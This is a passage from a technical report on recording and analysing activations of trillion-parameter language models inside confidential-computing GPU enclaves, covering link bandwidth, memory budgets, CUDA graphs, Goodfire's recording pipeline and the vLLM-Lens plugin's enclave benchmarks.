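Moving one layer's activations uses about 2% of a single context's bandwidth. Moving all 61 layers' activations would take slightly more than 12.1 GB/s, the fastest single-context result, which Yin and Wang measured on a B300.

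These figures assume large copies. A simple recording program might instead copy each vector as soon as the model computes it. The times below are estimates for a single context, assuming 35 µs for each 14 KB copy and Asad and Grunseid's measured speeds for the larger copies. A program can keep up only if copying takes less than one second for each second that the model runs.

| Recorded | How the program copies | Size of each copy | Copies per second | Copying time per second of running |
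|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Each token separately | 14 KB | 14,000 | 0.5 s |
| One layer | 1,000 tokens at a time | 14 MB | 14 | 0.02 s |
| All layers | Each token and layer separately | 14 KB | 854,000 | 30 s |
| All layers | Each token, with all its layers together | 874 KB | 14,000 | 1.7 s |
| All layers | Each layer, 1,000 tokens at a time | 14 MB | 854 | 1.3 s |

Copying each vector separately for a single layer takes half of the available time, even though the data would use only a small part of the link's capacity. Doing this for all layers would take 30 times as long as the model's own work, but combining the vectors into large copies would miss the target by only about a third.

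Using all eight GPUs closes that gap. Where each GPU holds an identical copy of the residual stream, each could send a different eighth of the recording, or 1.5 GB/s, which is well within the limit of one context. Recording three sites in every layer, as Gemma Scope does, would still take only 4.6 GB/s per GPU. Asad and Grunseid recommend spreading transfers like this but do not report the combined speed of eight GPUs, so a recording at that scale needs a test first. Spreading the transfers would not be enough for the program that copies each vector separately, because every GPU would still need almost four seconds to copy each second's data.

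The same arithmetic applies to a single conversation, where the model produces one token at a time. Copying 61 vectors separately adds about 2.1 ms to each token. If the program first gathers them into one block in GPU memory, the copy takes about 0.12 ms.

### Transfers between machines

Researchers may want to send activations to a second machine, for example to train a sparse autoencoder there while the model keeps running. Large clusters normally do this with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA because the network card is an outside device.

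The data has to go through both CPUs instead, as Asad and Grunseid explain. The first GPU encrypts the activations, and its confidential VM decrypts them and encrypts them again for the network. The second VM decrypts them and, if they are going to a GPU, encrypts them once more for that transfer. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this route, but it can't be faster than its slowest link.

At 10 GB/s, transferring the example model's activations for 3 billion tokens would take about 72 minutes for one layer and three days for all 61. Using several contexts or GPUs could shorten this if the network and the CPUs kept up. Poorly chosen network software could make the transfer far slower. When Yin and Wang disabled the direct links between the GPUs in one machine, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at only about 10 MB/s. At that speed,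 one layer would take 50 days.

Splitting the model itself across two machines is less of a bandwidth problem, provided each machine holds a block of consecutive layers. Only the residual stream at the boundary has to cross between them, which is 0.2 GB/s for the example model.

### Direct device assignment

The bounce buffer is needed because the confidential VM has no way to trust the GPU with direct access to its memory. An industry standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), is meant to change this. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The GPU first proves its identity and firmware to the VM, and the hardware at both ends sets up encryption on the PCIe connection. Once the VM accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets it read and write the VM's private memory directly. This removes the need for both the bounce buffer and software encryption on the CPU.

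Besides the GPU and the CPU, any PCIe switch between them must also be able to pass the encrypted traffic through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Operating systems and drivers need support too, and that support has arrived more slowly than the hardware. Intel says that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, and in 2025 it expected the host software later that year at the earliest. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the connection and authenticating devices in version 6.19, released in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still listed bounce buffers as the only option for both Hopper and Blackwell. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested a newer driver and a newer Linux version, and reported that the necessary support was still not shipping for their system. In October, *CVM-Store* (2026) described TDISP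 as "not yet widely commercially available". Anyone designing an enclave for a study that starts now should therefore plan on bounce buffers, even with Blackwell GPUs.

If TDISP brought the link back to its unprotected speed, recording all 61 layers of the example model would use less than a quarter of one GPU's link bandwidth. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to also allow GPUDirect RDMA inside the enclave if the network card supports the standard too. Commands are less certain to launch faster, because Verma and Drean found that most of the added launch time comes from setup, not encryption. TDISP protects data only while it travels between the VM and a device, so anything written to disk would still need separate encryption.

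## Fitting the model and the analysis into GPU memory

The slow link to the CPU makes GPU memory the best place for anything a study uses repeatedly, such as the model's weights and the analysis tool. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reserves only 700 MB of the roughly 183 GB usable on a B200, or 0.4%. The driver reserves this amount at start-up, and it doesn't grow with the workload. If a study runs out of GPU memory, the model or the tools are too big, and the same study would have struggled on an unprotected machine. But an unprotected machine can move the overflow to CPU memory with fairly little delay, while in confidential mode that is often too slow.

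### Drawing up the budget

The weights are usually the largest item. A trillion parameters take 2 TB in 16-bit precision and 500 GB in 4-bit. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work in 4-bit and released it that way, so expanding it to 16-bit adds no information. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, lists the 4-bit files of Kimi K2.6, which has the same shape, at about 594 GB. The files exceed 500 GB because some parts of the model stay in higher precision. The activations are 16-bit, so a recorded vector still takes 14 KB.

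The KV cache stores the data about earlier tokens that attention uses. With vLLM's standard settings for Kimi K2 Thinking, the cache on eight H200s has room for 715,072 tokens, at roughly 70 KB per token on each GPU. Recording one token's residual stream at every layer takes 874 KB, about 12 times as much.

The model also needs memory for temporary results, and the amount grows with the number of tokens in a batch. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* allows about 10 GB for this across the eight GPUs.

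Recording activations also requires GPU memory for a staging area. Goodfire copied each activation into a block of GPU memory set aside in advance, so that the model could keep running while a separate thread moved the data to the CPU. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, one layer takes 117 MB and all 61 layers take 7.2 GB. Holding two batches, so that one can fill while the other empties, takes 14 GB. A bigger staging area would not make up for a link that is too slow. If an H200 collects 12.2 GB/s and sends out 10.4 GB/s, 14 GB of free space fills in about eight seconds.

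The table adds up these items for a run that records every layer of the example model in 4-bit and trains one sparse autoencoder at the same time. It assumes an H200 reserves as much memory for confidential mode as a B200 does.

| Item | Eight H200s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU memory | 1,128 GB | 1,464 GB |
| Confidential mode | 6 GB | 6 GB |
| Weights | 594 GB | 594 GB |
| Working memory | 10 GB | 10 GB |
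| KV cache for 100,000 tokens, with a copy on every GPU | 56 GB | 56 GB |
| Staging area for two batches, all layers | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| One autoencoder in training | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Left over | 416 GB | 752 GB |

The example model therefore leaves plenty of room, but only because Moonshot AI released it in 4-bit. The next table compares other precisions and adds GLM-5.1, the 744-billion-parameter model from Pour Demain's enclave test. GLM-5.2 has the same number of parameters, and the cloud company Lyceum lists its files at 756 GB in 8-bit and 1,507 GB in 16-bit.

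| Model and precision | Weights | Left on eight H200s | Left on eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 4-bit | 594 GB | 534 GB | 870 GB |
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | about 1,000 GB | 128 GB | 464 GB |
| Kimi K2, 16-bit | about 2,000 GB | does not fit | does not fit |
| GLM-5.1, 8-bit | 756 GB | 372 GB | 708 GB |
| GLM-5.1, 16-bit | 1,507 GB | does not fit | 43 GB short |

Pour Demain must have used GLM-5.1 in 8-bit or less, since higher-precision versions don't fit on eight H200s. Even when a model's weights fit, too little memory may remain to use it. Kimi K2 in 8-bit leaves 128 GB free on eight H200s, but vLLM uses only 90% of GPU memory by default, which reduces the remainder to about 15 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* therefore lists 16 H200s for that version.

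### Memory for the analysis tool

A probe on one layer is a single vector and takes a few kilobytes. A sparse autoencoder has two large matrices, one to turn an activation into features and one to turn the features back into an activation. With 131,072 features and a width of 7,168:

parameters = 2 × 131,072 × 7,168 ≈ 1.88 billion

memory in training = 1.88 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 30 GB

The 16 bytes are four 32-bit numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient, and two running averages that Adam, the usual training algorithm, uses to set the size of each step. The AI company Applied Compute describes a mixed-precision scheme that stores the running averages in 16 bits but adds a 16-bit working copy of the weights alongside the 32-bit one. This reduces the total only to 14 bytes per parameter, or 26 GB.

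Training also needs memory for the batch. The autoencoder scores every feature before discarding all but a few, and for a batch of 4,096 tokens those scores take another 2.1 GB at 32-bit precision.

| Tool for the example model | Using it, in 16-bit | Training it, in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with 131,072 features | 3.8 GB | 30 GB |
| Autoencoder with 1,048,576 features | 30 GB | 240 GB |
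| 131,072 features at each of 61 layers | 229 GB | 1.8 TB |

Either machine has enough GPU memory for the 4-bit model and trained autoencoders for all 61 layers, but not enough to train all the autoencoders at once alongside the model. Cross-layer transcoders are even larger than the autoencoders.

One GPU can run out of memory even when the machine as a whole has enough. The 4-bit weights take 74 GB of each GPU, leaving 67 GB on an H200 and 109 GB on a B200. By default, vLLM reserves most of the remaining memory for its KV cache and leaves only about 14 GB of an H200 for other programs. An autoencoder in training won't fit unless vLLM's share of GPU memory is lowered to about 75%. Even if the autoencoder is on only one GPU, the cache shrinks on all eight, because in this layout it has to be the same size on every GPU. At 75%, the cache still has room for about 430,000 tokens, which is more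 than enough for recording.

### What backward passes add

To calculate gradients, a program runs the model forwards and then works back from the output, layer by layer, reusing many of the numbers from the forward pass.

Each expert in the example model computes two vectors of 2,048 numbers and multiplies them together, and the backward pass needs both. With nine active experts in each of 60 layers, these vectors use 4.4 MB per token, not counting attention. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore needs at least 4.4 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens needs at least 442 GB, which would take up most of the space left on eight H200s.

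The usual remedy is to save only the vector entering each layer and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. This reduces the saved data to 874 KB per token, or 87 GB for 100,000 tokens, but requires a second forward pass. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, so recomputing raises the total from about three forward passes' worth of work to four, an increase of a third. Attribution leaves the weights fixed and skips their gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much work as the forward pass, and recomputing raises the total from two to three, an increase of half. The extra work stays on the GPU, where confidential mode adds almost no overhead.

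Serving programs are built only to run models forwards, not to calculate gradients. Software that calculates gradients through 4-bit weights commonly expands them to 16-bit first. Expanding the whole example model would take 2 TB, but expanding one layer at a time takes about 34 GB, or 4.2 GB per GPU.

Backward passes already run inside enclaves. Tinfoil (2026) reports that its customer Workshop Labs fine-tunes large open models there on several GPUs, but gives no memory figures.

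### Spreading a model over several GPUs

On Hopper GPUs, the ordinary confidential mode gives each VM a single GPU, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Models too large for one GPU need Protected PCIe, a mode that puts all eight GPUs of a machine and the four switches between them into one confidential VM. This mode leaves traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, unencrypted to keep it fast. Security therefore depends on giving one customer the whole machine, even if the model needs only five of the GPUs.

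Blackwell machines are more flexible, because the host can divide them into partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang switched on a partition in 10 to 20 seconds. Inside a two-GPU partition, they measured 510 GB/s over NVLink, about 42 times as fast as one context's link to the CPU. They also started a four-GPU partition, but couldn't run work on it because of a software problem. Asad and Grunseid ran models on all eight B200s in their server in confidential mode. Software can also limit the choice of partition. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires users of its confidential containers to assign every GPU on a machine to the same VM.

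Partitions could separate the analysis from the model. NVIDIA's deployment guide for Kimi K2.6 uses four B200s to run NVIDIA's 4-bit version of the model. The other four GPUs, with a total of 732 GB, could go to a second confidential VM for the evaluator's code, so that only the recording software would share memory with the weights. However, activations would then have to pass through both VMs' memory instead of travelling over NVLink. That should be manageable for one layer, at 0.2 GB/s. One eight-GPU partition is better for studies that need every layer or change activations while the model runs.

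The host's software sets up these partitions, and Yin and Wang point out that attestation does not yet cover that software. A customer can check the GPUs and the state of the connection between them, but not the program that configured the switches or the routes it chose. A single GPU attached over PCIe does not have this gap.

Encrypting NVLink traffic on Blackwell slows it somewhat. Asad and Grunseid measured 11% to 12% less bandwidth when the GPUs' copy engines moved the data and 18% less when their processing cores did. They report a loss of about 10% for operations in which GPUs combine partial results, but the speeds they list for the most common one drop by 16%, from 185 GB/s without protection to 156 GB/s with it. Very small messages slow down the most, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

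The effect is small in everyday use. Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model with a loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. But the loss reached 14% when the model generated only 256 tokens per request, because most of the traffic between GPUs occurs while the model processes the prompt. Recording activations from existing texts involves only prompt processing, so 14% is the better figure for planning.

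In tensor parallelism, the GPUs split every calculation and combine their results in each layer. Data-parallel attention can reduce the traffic between GPUs by having each one handle the attention for its own texts. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a model using tensor parallelism for attention lost 14.5% of its throughput, while another using data-parallel attention lost 1.9%. The models and the number of GPUs differed, so the layout may not account for the whole gap. Data-parallel attention also helps with recording, because each GPU holds different activations instead of a copy of the same ones.

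### Models that need more than one machine

Two machines with eight H200s each have 2,256 GB of GPU memory in total, enough for Kimi K2 in 16-bit with about 250 GB to spare. Two B200 machines would leave over 900 GB. The difficulty is the connection between the machines, because confidential mode blocks the fast network route between their GPUs' memory.

This restricts how researchers can divide the model. For Kimi K2 in 8-bit, vLLM gives two layouts for 16 GPUs. One puts half of the layers on each machine, which keeps traffic between the machines small even when a backward pass sends gradients back. The other spreads the experts over all 16 GPUs, so tokens have to cross the network in nearly every layer, which makes it a poor choice for an enclave.

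Kimi K3 shows how soon this can become a problem. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), its experts are stored in 4-bit, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up at least 1.4 TB. A machine with eight B200s would have less than 70 GB left for everything else. Umans, a company that serves the model, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that the smallest working setup is two such machines. NVIDIA's guide specifies 32 H200s, or four machines. Umans spread the experts across both machines and relied on the fast network route, so its setup would not carry over to an enclave.

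Newer GPUs may avoid the problem for a while. Yin and Wang found 267 GiB of memory on each B300, or about 2.3 TB on a machine with eight. Judging by capacity alone, one such machine could hold Kimi K3 and leave several hundred gigabytes for analysis, but a study would need to test this first.

### Offloading to CPU memory

When a model or its data won't fit in GPU memory, the standard solution is to keep part of it in CPU memory and fetch it when needed. CPU memory is plentiful, with 2 TB in Discoverer's H200 machines. In confidential mode, how well this works depends mainly on how often the data has to cross the link between CPU and GPU.

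Confidential mode slows a model most when the GPU must fetch weights from CPU memory at every step. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running OPT-66B, which has 132 GB of weights, on one H100 with 80 GB of memory, using FlexGen to keep the remaining weights in CPU memory and load them layer by layer. Turning on confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%, as the speed of the CPU-GPU link fell from about 64 GB/s to 6 GB/s. Fine-tuning throughput fell by 36.2% for OPT-30B, with part of its data in CPU memory, and by 14% for the smaller OPT-13B, which had less data to move.

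Tan and colleagues then showed that software can recover much of this loss with PipeLLM, a system that predicts which data the GPU will ask for next and encrypts it in advance. The predictions are usually easy, because a model always uses its layers in the same order. But the messages are numbered, so one wrong prediction can invalidate everything encrypted after it. PipeLLM limits the damage by reordering requests and sending empty ones to fill gaps. It kept the loss below 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. It may help less on newer machines. Tan and colleagues traced the delay to the CPU's encryption speed, but Yin and Wang's later tests suggest it comes from a shortage of secure copy channels.

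Swapping whole models is less damaging but still slow. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 switched between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as requests came in. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because models took longer to load with it on. An interpretability study might swap only once, removing the model after recording to make room for training. Reloading the example model's 594 GB over eight links at 10 GB/s each would take under ten seconds at best, so one swap would add little time if the loading software is efficient.

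A server that reloads a KV cache from CPU memory can start answering almost as quickly in confidential mode as without it. Yin and Wang stored 1.1 GiB of a small model's cache in CPU memory and measured how long a B300 took to start answering after reloading it. Confidential mode raised the time from 405 to 935 ms, or by 131%, but turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling brought it down to 413 ms. Nearly all of the delay had come from large transfers competing with the scheduler's small ones. On an RTX Pro 6000, the server started answering three times faster when it stored only the parts of the cache it had seen at least twice.

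Offloading can therefore work when the GPU does a lot of computation for each byte it fetches. GLM-5.1 in 16-bit is 43 GB too large for eight B200s, and a study would need perhaps another 100 GB for its own data. Keeping 150 GB of weights in CPU memory would add about 1.9 seconds to every pass through the model, assuming all eight links run at 10 GB/s at once. That is far too slow for a conversation, where each pass produces one token. But a batch of 32,768 tokens from existing texts takes about 2.3 seconds to process at Goodfire's rate, so the transfers would at worst nearly double the time.

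Offloading is less worthwhile when training an autoencoder. If the CPU keeps Adam's running averages and updates the weights, every step must send 3.8 GB of gradients to the CPU and 3.8 GB of new weights back to the GPU. At 10 GB/s this takes about 0.75 seconds, while the computation for 4,096 tokens takes less than 0.1 seconds at the training speed Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s.

### Recognising a shortage and making room

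The clearest sign of a memory shortage is an out-of-memory error, which may occur at start-up or hours later when an unusually long text arrives. Discoverer warns that such crashes can happen if vLLM's share of GPU memory exceeds 95%. Some interpretability libraries leave it to the user to prevent these errors. In the speed comparison for *vLLM-Lens*, the recording tool that Pour Demain used, the testers had to adjust batch sizes for other libraries to avoid running out of memory.

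A memory shortage can also slow inference without causing an error. When vLLM runs out of cache space, it pauses some requests and logs a preemption warning. If it then moves their cache to CPU memory, the study is offloading unintentionally. The engineering company Fixstars (2026) loaded GLM-5.1 on eight H200s and found it too slow to be practical, with a 90th-percentile wait of 59 seconds for the first token. Using data-parallel attention and sending related requests to the same GPU roughly tripled the cache capacity and cut that wait to 3.8 seconds.

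Long waits can come from a limit on simultaneous requests as well as from full memory. Phala (2026) tested GLM-5.2 with prompts of 8,000 tokens in an enclave with eight H200s. The longest waits for a first token rose from 8.6 seconds with 32 users to 63 seconds with 64. The server ran at most 48 requests at once, a limit connected with a speed-up technique called speculative decoding, so some of the 64 users would have had to queue even if memory wasn't full. Confidential mode makes the cause harder to find because it disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing work on the GPU. Researchers have to rely on the serving program's logs and memory statistics.

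The KV cache is usually the easiest place to free GPU memory. With plain tensor parallelism on eight H200s, every GPU keeps a full copy of Kimi K2's cache. vLLM's decode context parallelism option can instead store a different eighth of the cache on each GPU. This raised the cache's capacity from 715,072 to 5.7 million tokens, and the model generated text 43% faster.

Storing the cache in 8-bit instead of 16-bit halves its size. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that this raised Kimi K2.6's capacity from about 686,000 to 1.37 million tokens. The drawback for interpretability is that later tokens' activations change slightly because they are computed from the rounded values. A study should use the same setting throughout, preferably the one the model's owner uses in practice.

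Recording from existing texts needs very little cache because the server only has to keep entries for the texts it is currently processing, which take about 0.6 GB per GPU for a batch of 8,192 tokens. Limiting text length and the number of simultaneous requests frees most of the remaining cache space for the analysis tool. Discoverer's first suggestion for a full cache is to raise vLLM's share of GPU memory, but in a study that would leave less memory for the tool.

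## Recording activations, and using them, while the model runs

A trillion-parameter model and its analysis tools can fit on one protected machine, but researchers still have to get the activations out of the program that runs the model. Simple research software makes this easy but is far too slow for large recordings. Goodfire gives 100 tokens per second as an example speed for a simple program, and at that rate its 3 billion tokens would have taken 347 days. Fast serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can process a hundred times as many tokens per second. They gain this speed by rearranging the work, which makes activations hard to reach and label.

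### Why fast servers are hard to record

A server keeps its GPUs busy by merging requests as they arrive. Goodfire explains that SGLang joins the tokens of unrelated texts into one long row, so each layer's activations come out as a single block with no markers between texts. A mask stops tokens from attending to neighbouring texts, so the activations are correct, but the recording program needs the server's records to match each activation to its text.

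Long texts cause the opposite problem, because the server cuts them into pieces to limit memory use and processes each piece in a separate pass, perhaps alongside different texts each time. If it cuts a 20,000-token document into pieces of 8,192 tokens, the activations arrive in three parts, and the fifth token of the second part is token 8,197 of the document.

When a model is sharded, or split across GPUs, a vector copied at the wrong moment may be incomplete. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP's update, when the GPUs had already combined their partial results, so it needed no code to reassemble the vectors.

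CUDA graphs are the hardest of these optimisations to work around. Researchers usually record activations with a hook, which is Python code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. When the server replays a graph, the GPU repeats the stored operations without running any Python, so the hook never runs. Most tools therefore switch graphs off and use eager mode, despite its higher overhead in an enclave.

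### Recording during prefill and during decode

Goodfire avoided much of this difficulty by generating its texts beforehand and recording only while the model read them. The model processes thousands of tokens in one pass when it reads a text (prefill), but adds only one token to each conversation per pass when it writes (decode). Both kinds of pass go through all the layers and need a similar number of commands, so prefill needs far fewer commands per token.

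As a rough estimate, suppose that a pass in eager mode takes 1,500 commands and that confidential mode adds 20 µs to each, or 30 ms in total. That adds less than 4 µs per token in a prefill pass of 8,192 tokens, about 0.5 ms per token in a decode pass for 64 conversations, and the full 30 ms per token in a decode pass for a single conversation. The actual delay in prefill should be even lower, because each operation is large and the next command can arrive while the GPU is busy.

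Goodfire decided not to support CUDA graphs because it expected them to matter mainly in decode. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) suggests that they can also matter in prefill. On four unprotected GB300 GPUs, a 120-billion-parameter model processed prompts 1.93 times faster with the whole pass in one graph than in eager mode. But the test sent one request at a time, which left the GPUs idle between commands. A recording run packs many texts into each pass, so it should lose less speed without graphs, but a team that records short texts in small batches would need to measure the loss.

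Researchers can record activations for the model's own answers by running them back through it later, so they need to work during decode only when they want to intervene as the model generates text, for instance to steer it or to stop an answer that a probe has flagged.

### Goodfire's recording system

Goodfire built its system by modifying SGLang. The main aim was to keep the model from ever waiting for the CPU or the disk, which run at different speeds. The data goes through five steps:

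1. When the model finishes the chosen layer, the program copies the activations to a staging buffer in GPU memory. The copy is fast because the data stays on the GPU.
2. The program adds a small record to a queue in CPU memory. The record contains a reference to the staged data, information about which texts it came from, and a CUDA event, which is a marker that the GPU sets when the staging copy is complete.
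3. A separate thread takes records from the queue and waits for each event. It then copies the activations into pinned CPU memory, also reserved in advance.
4. A writer thread separates the block into individual texts and works out each token's position in its original document. This code has to know whether the server was in prefill or decode, because SGLang uses the same field names with different meanings in the two modes.
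5. The writer compresses the data and saves it in large batches, which evens out differences between the speed of the model and the speed of the disk.

At 14,000 tokens per second, one node of eight GPUs takes about 60 hours to process 3 billion tokens, and the ten nodes that Goodfire describes would take about six. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the recorded activations and used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it, with code built on the recording system.

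### What confidential mode would change

Goodfire did not run this system in an enclave, so the effects in the next table are inferences from tests of other software. The table covers recording one layer in batches of 8,192 tokens.

| Step | Likely effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Copy to the staging buffer | Almost none, since the data stays on the GPU |
| Queue of small records | None for the queue itself; waiting for a CUDA event takes tens of microseconds longer |
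| Copy to CPU memory | About 12 ms per batch instead of 2 ms, and the copy blocks the thread that requests it |
| Pinned memory | May lose its usual speed advantage |
| Separating, compressing and writing | More competition for the CPU, which also has to decrypt the GPU's data and encrypt the disk's |
| Running the model without CUDA graphs | A few per cent in large prefill batches, much more in decode |

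The blocked copy would be the most serious problem in a simpler program, but Goodfire already makes these copies on a separate thread. Yin and Wang used the same arrangement to speed up vLLM in confidential mode. Python normally runs only one thread at a time, but the arrangement works because other threads can run while one waits inside a CUDA call.

The copying thread could still delay the model if the two share a CUDA context, because its large copies would then use the same secure channels as the small transfers that the server needs for its next pass. Recording one layer in prefill would probably add little delay beyond that of confidential mode itself, because that layer's copies occupy the link only about 2% of the time. Recording all 61 layers through one GPU would keep the link busy all the time, so the server's own transfers would have to wait unless the program spread its copies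 over several GPUs.

The choice of server may also matter. Verma and Drean report that NVIDIA has adapted both SGLang and its own server, TensorRT-LLM, to confidential mode, partly by moving blocking copies to a worker thread. Confidential mode slowed text generation by as little as 1% on an adapted server, but by about 30% on standard vLLM under heavy load and by over 100% with few users. Anyone building on Goodfire's approach could start from a newer version of SGLang, which already includes those changes. The comparison covers only a few models on particular software versions, though, so researchers should measure the slowdown on their own server.

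### vLLM-Lens

Goodfire's system suits large recordings for training, but evaluators more often want to apply a probe or a steering vector to particular prompts and see the result immediately. The UK AI Security Institute built *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for otherwise unmodified vLLM, for this purpose.

A researcher adds an option to an ordinary request, such as a list of layers to record. The plugin installs hooks in the worker processes that run the model on each GPU. Since vLLM mixes requests in the same pass, the hooks look up where each request begins and ends and apply the operation only to that request's tokens. The plugin can therefore steer one request and record another while a third runs normally. It moves the recorded vectors to CPU memory, compresses them there without loss, and returns them with the model's answer.

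Steering has to run on every GPU that shares a layer, because it changes the calculation. Recording runs on only one of them, because the others hold identical copies of the residual stream. On an ordinary machine this avoids duplicate work, but in an enclave it sends the whole recording through one GPU's slow link instead of spreading it across all the GPUs' links.

The developers compared the plugin with other tools by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model, on one GPU and recording one layer at every token. The plugin was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard research library, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library. It was also 10.6 times faster than a version of the tool nnsight that runs on vLLM. In a provisional test, a newer version of nnsight matched the plugin on one GPU but was 1.9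 times slower on four. The developers ran all these tests on the cluster they had used to tune the plugin, which may have favoured it.

They also timed three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using models of up to a trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs used | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
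| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

These times show that probing a trillion-parameter model can take minutes on ordinary hardware. They don't measure how well the probes detected lies. The three largest models needed several machines, with a block of layers on each. This layout also suits an enclave best.

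The plugin works only with the residual stream, and recording anything else requires editing its code. It therefore provides two of the four instruments in Pour Demain's design (activation capture and steering), but not expert-routing analysis or input gradients.

### The test in an enclave

Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens inside an enclave with eight H200s on Tinfoil's platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise the results as an overhead of 33% to 38% for GLM-5.1, but their table appears to combine results from two models. It lists times in seconds for an unnamed model, with separate percentages for GLM-5.1 in brackets.

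| Configuration | Unnamed model, protection off | Unnamed model, protection on | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Standard vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not reported |
| vLLM-Lens, in eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

On this reading, 33.4% is the figure for recording from GLM-5.1, and 38.3% is the figure for the other model. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme of an event held jointly with Pour Demain, supports this reading. It reports 5–7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model. That is GLM-5.1's size, and the range fits the 6.7% in the table. The low figure applies to a server that answers prompts with its graphs on, so an evaluator who wants activations should plan for the higher figure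 for recording.

The row for standard vLLM in eager mode lets us separate the time added by the hooks from the time added by eager mode. Protection added 0.049 seconds with graphs and 0.525 seconds in eager mode without hooks, more than ten times as much. Adding the plugin raised the protected time by another 0.054 seconds, or 2.6%. With protection off, the run with the plugin was 0.022 seconds faster than the run without it, so part of that 2.6% could be noise. GLM-5.1 has no matching row, but its increase from 6.7% to 33.4% follows the same pattern.

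The percentage rises because eager mode increases the number of encrypted commands much more than it increases the total running time. With graphs, the server sent a few commands for each token. In eager mode it sent hundreds, and protection added time to every one. If protection had added only a fixed amount of time, the percentage would have fallen, because switching to eager mode made the unprotected run 3.6 times slower.

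Other tests mostly show the same effect. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead of confidential mode in vLLM, and Asad and Grunseid also measured a larger slowdown without graphs. But Yin and Wang report that eager mode slowed protected and unprotected runs equally on a B300. They give no figures for this, and they ran 128 requests at once on a single GPU, where each command starts more work and the delay is easier to hide. The delay is much harder to hide for an evaluator who sends a few prompts at a time to a model spread over eight GPUs.

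In the same table, giving up CUDA graphs slows the server far more than confidential computing does. A protected server with graphs took 0.494 seconds, less than a third of the time an unprotected server took in eager mode. The slowdown from giving up graphs is smaller in large batches. In the OPT-30B benchmark, with 1,000 answers to generate, vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. Running many prompts together is therefore the easiest way to reduce both slowdowns.

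McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that software not adapted for enclaves already works well enough, which is fair for a study of a few thousand prompts. Their post does not give the prompt lengths or the number of simultaneous requests and repeats, so the exact percentages may not hold for other workloads.

### Recording without giving up CUDA graphs

Changing a setting may recover some of the speed. According to vLLM, its eager option turns off both CUDA graphs and a compiler that combines small operations into larger ones. A different setting turns off only the graphs, so the compiler would still reduce the number of operations to launch. Nobody has tested whether vLLM-Lens's hooks work with the compiler on, and Python hooks often conflict with such compilers.

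McCann-Sayles and Verma propose keeping only the hooked layers in eager mode and leaving the rest on graphs, but they have not built this. SGLang already has a suitable mechanism in the "breakable" graphs that LMSYS describes. A programmer marks a function that should run normally. When the server reaches that function while recording a graph, it stops recording, runs the function, and then starts a new segment. Every replay runs the segments and the marked functions in the same order, so a marked hook would fire each time.

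Prompt processing is 1.70 times faster with breakable graphs than in eager mode on the 120-billion-parameter model, and 1.60 times faster on GLM-5.2, a close relative of the model in Pour Demain's test. The graphs take only 2.4 GB of memory for GLM-5.2. Hooking one layer out of 61 would add one break to the sequence, and nearly all the other commands would stay inside graphs. LMSYS did not test recording hooks or confidential mode, so it is reasonable to expect the saving in an enclave, but it still has to be measured. SGLang now uses breakable graphs for prefill by default, so an old-style hook placed inside a segment would silently record nothing on replay.

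A different solution is to make the recording part of the graph. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, replace the Python hook with a native GPU operation that copies the activation into a ring buffer, a block of GPU memory that the program reuses from the start when it reaches the end. Because the operation runs entirely on the GPU, the server can include it in a graph like any other operation. A separate CPU thread collects the data in large batches and matches it with a list of requests and token positions prepared in advance.

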